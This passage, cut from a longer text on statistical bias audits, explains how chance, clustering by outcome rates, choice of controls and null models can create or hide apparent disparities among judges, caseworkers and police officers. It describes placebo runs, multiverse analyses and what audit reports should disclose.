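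Judges' caseloads suggest that chance alone could make some of them look far more biased than others. The revised version of Bastian's *Racially Disparate Sentencing Patterns Prevalent Amongst Federal Judges* covers 1,116 judges. The median judge had 263 sentences, including 69 of Black defendants and 41 of Hispanic defendants. Suppose that sentences for similar defendants vary with a standard deviation equal to a factor of two. The racial gap measured for a judge with 69 Black and 150 white defendants would then have a standard error of about 10%. If all 1,116 judges had caseloads like this and the same true gap of 13%, the most extreme would still appear to give Black defendants sentences nearly 60% longer than white defendants. A judge with only 20 Black and 45 white defendants, whose result was three standard errors above the average, would appear to give Black defendants sentences about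 twice as long.

The effects of missing data and unmeasured factors are harder to quantify. The researchers adjusted for the minimum sentence under the federal guidelines, criminal history, four broad types of crime, whether the defendant pleaded guilty, and several personal characteristics. But their database had no sentences from several districts and less than a third of the sentences from six others. They also did not rely on random assignment of cases to judges, so a judge with unusual cases could look biased.

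The journal version, *Racial Disparities in Criminal Sentencing Vary Considerably across Federal Judges*, reports how much the gap varies between judges instead of listing them. The Black-white gap in sentence length is 13% on average and 39% for a judge one standard deviation above that. Bastian gives 71% for two standard deviations. These figures are consistent if Black defendants' sentences are 13% longer on average, as Bastian writes. The journal's abstract says instead that white defendants' sentences are 13% shorter, which is a slightly larger gap and doesn't match the other figures.

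The 39% may already be corrected for noise, but the abstract leaves this unclear. It refers to judges' "estimated" disparity, which could mean the spread of separately calculated estimates or a model's estimate of the true spread. The model's estimate would need no further correction. If the figure is instead the spread of separate estimates, removing noise of 10% per judge would lower it to about 35%, and it would fall further if some judges had small caseloads. It is safest to treat 39% as an upper figure.

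In *"The most discriminatory federal judges" update*, the statistician Andrew Gelman asked for a small graph for each judge, which would be simpler than a ranking. Each graph would plot actual sentences against the sentences the model would predict without knowing the judge, with one dot per defendant, coloured by racial group. A reader could then see whether a large estimated gap came from a consistent pattern or from a few long sentences.

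Some of the researchers later compared judicial districts instead of judges. In *Federal criminal sentencing*, Topaz, Ning and colleagues (2023) found significant unexplained differences between white and minority defendants in 14 districts. A district has many more cases than a judge, so its estimate is less noisy. But the differences could come from judges, prosecutors or defence lawyers, so the result doesn't show who is responsible.

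Publishing scores can also change how people decide. *Transparency in Sentencing*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy about the release of the sentencing database, discusses an early analysis that found significant racial differences for more than 30 judges. That count means little without the number of judges tested, since 600 judges who all ignored race would produce about 30 such results at the 5% level. The post warns that a judge who sees an apparent bias on a public dashboard, even one due to chance, might start adjusting sentences by race to remove it. Auditors could check for this, because the racial gaps would then vary less from judge to judge than chance alone would produce. The post still favours releasing the data, because scrutiny of outliers is more likely to make sentencing consistent than to make it merely look consistent.

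## Which sensitivity analyses expose a gap made by the grouping?

A sensitivity analysis repeats an audit with one choice changed, to see whether the finding depends on that choice. If the auditor created a gap by sorting caseworkers on their approval rates, the gap will remain after most of the usual changes, because the caseworkers are still sorted that way in every version. Readers may then mistake the gap for a real one, since they usually trust a finding that holds up under many changes. The useful checks are those that give different results for a false gap and a real one.

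### The placebo run

In a placebo run, the auditor removes any real differences between decision-makers and then repeats the whole audit:

1. Shuffle the 6,000 approvals and rejections at random among comparable cases, leaving each caseworker with 100.
2. Calculate 60 new approval rates and form new strict and lenient halves.
3. Record the gap between the new halves.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and count how often the shuffled gap is at least as wide as the real one.

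In version A, the gap in the unshuffled data is about 8 points. The shuffled gaps also average about 8 and mostly fall between 6.5 and 9.5, so the auditor has no evidence of a gap beyond what the grouping produces. In version B, the unshuffled gap is about 11.3 points, and the shuffled gaps still average 8. At the 5% level, the placebo run detects the differences in version B about 95% of the time.

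Step 2 is essential. If the auditor shuffles the outcomes but keeps the original halves, the shuffled gaps centre on zero and rarely exceed 2.6 points. The 8-point gap between identical caseworkers then looks overwhelming. (The Cook County simulation had no clusters to form again, because it measured the spread between individual judges.)

*ClusterDE*, a method for finding genes that differ between types of cell, uses another kind of placebo. It runs the same clustering and the same test on the real data and on similar synthetic data with only one type of cell. For caseworkers, the synthetic data would keep the spread of true rates but draw them all from a single bell curve. In version B, that would produce a gap of 11.3 points, as wide as the real one. So although the shuffle shows that the caseworkers in version B differ, the one-type placebo gives no evidence that they fall into two types.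 An auditor who writes about "strict" and "lenient" types needs both checks.

Shuffling can raise a false alarm when cases are not independent. *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* (Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues, 2021) applied models that schools use to rate teachers to pupils' height, which teachers cannot affect. Among New York fourth graders, the estimated teacher "effects" on height had a standard deviation of 0.22 standard deviations of height, or about 0.65 inches. The figures for maths and reading were only slightly larger, at 0.29 and 0.26. The researchers then shuffled pupils among teachers 499 times and re-estimated the model for height each time. In 95% of the shuffles, the standard deviation of the effects was 0.06 or less, so sampling noise alone could not explain the original result for height.

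The explanation was influences that a whole class shared in a particular year, possibly including how staff had measured its pupils. Shuffling individual pupils breaks up the classes and removes these influences from the benchmark. The same would happen in version A if both members of a couple always got the same decision. The real gap would be 11.3 points, but shuffling individual applications would give a benchmark of 8 points, and the office would look just like version B. Shuffling whole couples would give the correct benchmark of 11.3 points.

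### Other ways of forming the clusters

An auditor can also change the number of clusters, the cut-off, the algorithm or the number of cases per decision-maker. The table gives the resulting gaps in percentage points.

| Comparison | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict and lenient halves | 8 | 11 |
| Outer two of three k-means clusters | 12 | 17 |
| Strictest and most lenient fifths | 14 | 20 |
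| Halves, using 25 random cases per caseworker | 16 | 18 |

The false gap in version A appears in every row and widens as the groups become more extreme, as a real gap would. The auditor therefore learns little from changing the cut-off or the algorithm unless each variant has its own placebo run.

Changing the number of cases per caseworker is more informative. Going from 25 random cases each to all 100 halves the gap in version A but reduces it by only a little over a third in version B. Raising the minimum caseload also reduces noise, but it removes people with few cases from the audit, and they may be new recruits. Bitler and colleagues required only seven pupils per teacher, a minimum they describe as common in teacher evaluation. With seven cases, the noise in a 50% approval rate has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

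Audits of geographical data have a similar problem, because a disparity can appear or disappear when the boundaries move. In *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*, Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the map in several ways when they look for groups that a model treats differently according to where they spend time.

Another common check is whether decision-makers stay in the same cluster when the auditor resamples the data, but this can be badly misleading. If the auditor draws new samples, with replacement, from each caseworker's own 100 cases, only about 15 of the 60 caseworkers will change halves in version A, and about 12 in version B. Membership looks 75% stable in version A, even though it means nothing there, because every resample reuses the original cases and carries over their chance variation. The auditor should compare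 separate sets of cases instead. If the auditor splits each caseworker's cases into two sets of 50, about 30 caseworkers will change halves in version A, as many as expected by chance, and about 24 in version B.

Comparing different years also exposes temporary influences like those in the height study. Teachers' estimated effects on height correlated at between −0.17 and zero from one year to the next, compared with 0.44 to 0.59 for their effects on maths. But a real difference can be temporary too, such as when a caseworker becomes stricter after a reprimand. And caseworkers may stay in the same group each year only because of how the office routes its cases.

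### Differences, ratios and odds

Reporting a group gap on several scales shows whether a finding depends on the choice of scale, which it often does when the clusters have different overall rates. It can also expose shared noise. In the office of identical caseworkers who approve 50% of men and 20% of women, splitting them by overall approval rate gives these results:

| | Men approved | Women approved | Difference in points | Approval ratio (women/men) | Odds ratio (men/women) |
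|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient half | 54.4% | 22.8% | 31.6 | 0.42 | 4.0 |
| Strict half | 45.6% | 17.2% | 28.4 | 0.38 | 4.0 |

The lenient half looks less fair by the percentage-point difference, fairer by the approval ratio, and no different by the odds ratio. The odds ratios match because, when the numbers of men and women are fixed, noise in the overall rate is almost unrelated to noise in the log-odds gap. A real difference in how the two halves treat women would usually have the same direction on all three scales.

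The check does not expose a gap in the sorting rate itself, because approval rates such as the 54% and 46% in version A differ on every scale. Disagreement between scales also does not prove that a finding is false.

### Adjusting for caseload

Suppose half of the applications in version A are complete and half are incomplete, and every caseworker approves 80% of the complete ones and 20% of the others. The office assigns applications at random, so some caseworkers receive more complete ones by chance. The auditor can adjust for this by subtracting the number of approvals expected for each caseworker's mix of applications from the actual number. The gap between the two halves of the caseworkers then shrinks from 8 points to 6.4. The remaining 6.4 points are still noise, so although the gap persists after adjustment, an auditor who concludes that the caseworkers decide differently will be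 wrong.

Suppose managers give half of these identical caseworkers 60 complete applications each and the other half 40 each. The unadjusted gap rises to about 12.5 points, and adjustment brings it back to 6.4. The placebo run shows that routing explains the increase only if the auditor shuffles complete and incomplete applications separately, which also gives a gap of 12.5. Shuffling them all together gives a gap of only 8, so the effect of routing looks like a difference between caseworkers. Both adjustment and separate shuffling require a record of which applications were complete.

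Adjustment can also hide a real disparity. Suppose two caseworkers each receive the same 100 applications and decide which ones are complete. One marks 20 as incomplete and the other marks 40. Both reject everything they mark as incomplete and approve 75% of the rest, so the first approves 60 applications and the second 45. An auditor who adjusts for completeness will find no difference between them.

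Pina-Sánchez, Hamilton and Tennant use causal diagrams to analyse this problem in *Estimating Discrimination in Sentencing*. They separate facts settled before the judge considers the case, such as the type of drug, from those the judge decides, such as whether remorse is genuine. If prejudice affects how a judge reads a defendant's remorse, and remorse affects the sentence, adjusting for remorse removes part of the discrimination from the estimate. But if remorse really differs between groups, leaving it out makes a legitimate difference look like discrimination. They conclude that researchers should always adjust for the facts settled beforehand, and report results with and without adjustment for those the judge decides.

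In 72,943 federal drug-trafficking sentences from 2020 to 2023, Hispanic defendants' sentences were 11% shorter than those of similar white defendants when the model left out five disputed controls, including pre-trial detention and the final offence level. They were 5% longer when it included all five. Across the 31 possible combinations of the disputed controls, 95% of the estimates fell between 18% shorter and 18% longer, so reporting only the models with none or all of these controls would have understated the uncertainty. For Black defendants, the corresponding range was 4% to 12% longer. These ranges reflect the choice of controls and do not include sampling error.

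Pina-Sánchez and colleagues also advise against adjusting for judges' characteristics, because this could remove differences in prejudice. That advice seems too strong where courts assign cases at random, because a judge's characteristics are then unrelated to the defendant's race. Giving each judge a separate baseline should therefore barely change the average racial gap.

One recommended check for missing controls is to calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the result. In 2,116 English and Welsh shoplifting cases, men were at least 26% more likely than women to receive a custodial sentence, immediate or suspended. An unrecorded factor could explain this away only if it raised the chance of custody by 84% and was 84% more common among men. The 84% figure applies to the central estimate. The confidence interval almost reaches zero difference, and a factor of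 roughly 20% on both counts would be enough to make it reach zero.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, propose a different way to choose controls when decision-makers have a clear, measurable aim. The auditor first estimates how well each decision would serve that aim, using, for example, the risk of reoffending, and then adjusts for that estimate alone. A characteristic that does not help predict risk therefore cannot be used to justify a disparity. Finally, the auditor tests how much unrecorded factors could change the result.

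Careful adjustment can greatly shorten a list of decision-makers suspected of bias. In *Doubly Robust Internal Benchmarking and False Discovery Rates for Detecting Racial Bias*, Ridgeway and MacDonald (2009) used data on 500,000 pedestrian stops in New York City in 2006 to assess the nearly 3,000 police officers who regularly took part in such stops. After adjusting for the circumstances of the stops and limiting the expected share of false accusations among flagged officers, they flagged 15 for stopping an unusually large share of Black and Hispanic people. This does not clear the other officers, who may all share a bias.

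### What would a fair system look like?

Every placebo run needs a null model, a description of how the data would look if nothing were wrong. Even a null model of "no difference" requires the auditor to decide what should not differ, and between whom. If a national agency's auditor shuffles applications across the whole country, any regional difference counts as a possible problem. Shuffling only within regions treats all regional differences as acceptable, even if one regional office is far too strict.

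*A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, November 2026) presents a protocol for measuring how much this choice matters. It simulates cities of 800 residents, some with fair decision systems and some with unfair ones. Among pairs of people with similar merit, it measures how often the worse decision goes to the one who lives where the protected group is more common. Even a fair system scores above zero, because some of these outcomes occur by chance.

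In some of the fair cities, bad outcomes were concentrated in certain areas for reasons unrelated to merit or to the protected group, as might happen with local labour markets. In any one city, these areas can overlap by chance with those where the protected group lives. When Jafta and colleagues compared such cities with a fair world in which only merit affected outcomes, they declared 15.9% of them unfair. When they compared the same measured disparities with the correct fair world, which included the local clustering, they declared 5.3% unfair, close to the intended 5%.

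The merit-only model's wrong assumption caused more false flags as the sample grew. The model flagged 11.0% of fair cities with 400 residents and 21.4% of those with 1,600, while the correct model stayed near 5%. A larger sample makes the model's error easier to detect, and the audit counts that error as unfairness.

Real auditors do not know the correct model, so under the protocol they approximate acceptable regional variation with a smooth map. With a moderately detailed map, the audit raised false alarms in 4.4% of fair cities and detected 46.6% of unfair ones. With the most detailed map, false alarms fell to 0.6% but detection fell to 11.0%, because the map also absorbed much of the unfairness. Auditors cannot tell from the data which regional differences are legitimate, so Jafta and colleagues want the regulator to fix the level of detail before anyone examines the outcomes, and the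 auditor to also report the verdict for coarser and finer maps.

Borrowing a threshold from another population can produce more false positives. In a more realistic test, where the auditor had to estimate merit and the protected group's geography, a borrowed threshold flagged 9.2% of fair cities as unfair. Recalculating the threshold for each city reduced this to 3.4%, but that audit detected only 22.4% of unfair cities, so passing it is weak evidence of fairness.

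For caseworkers, exact equality is also a debatable standard. If their true rates varied by only 2 points and each had 2,500 cases, the office would almost always fail a test of "no difference", though many managers would accept that much variation. An auditor can build that tolerance into the null model. In version A, allowing a 2-point spread of true rates raises the benchmark gap from 8.0 to 8.6 points.

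### What the audit report should disclose

A published figure should be reported with its benchmark. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, studied audits that recommend one of several methods for making a model fairer. Hiding race and sex labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with all the labels and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. The reruns also used different samples of the data, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the first is clearly not enough on its own to show that missing labels make audits unreliable. Tomar proposes nine items that every audit report should state, including this rerun rate.

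A report that clusters decision-makers should disclose:

- which cases and decision-makers the auditor excluded, and the minimum caseload
- the rule that formed the clusters, and whether the same cases also supplied the comparison
- the observed gap beside the placebo gap, and which cases the auditor treated as interchangeable
- the gap on held-out cases, with its uncertainty, and how many decision-makers changed cluster
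- the results for other groupings and on other scales
- each case characteristic used for adjustment, who determines it, and the results without the disputed ones
- the differences that the auditor would accept in a fair system, and when the auditor fixed that standard

A drawback of running more checks is that an auditor has more results to choose from. Combining four cluster counts, three minimum caseloads, three scales and two sets of controls already gives 72 analyses. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) shows that the same model can get vastly different fairness scores depending on how it is evaluated, so a dishonest developer could make a discriminatory model look fair.

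It is best to fix the checks in advance and report all of them. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) recommends planning and preregistering a multiverse analysis, or at least doing one afterwards. A multiverse analysis repeats the analysis under every defensible combination of choices to find out which ones change the conclusion. Preregistration is still rare in this field, and Pina-Sánchez and colleagues knew of only three sentencing studies that had done it.

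Reporting every analysis is not enough if all of them are circular. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024) describes a correction for trying many analyses. The auditor runs the full set of analyses on the real data and on shuffled copies, then compares the smallest p-value from the real data with the smallest from each copy. If the auditor also repeats the clustering on each copy, this corrects for both grouping decision-makers by their outcome rates and choosing among the results.

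A plan can contain mistakes. *Qistas* (2026) is a protocol for testing the fairness of language models. Its public hypotheses and a list of what it will not test were registered in October 2026. In its first field test, human reviewers still found defects in the test items that an automated check had missed. Auditors should therefore be free to correct a plan if they publish the original and date every change.
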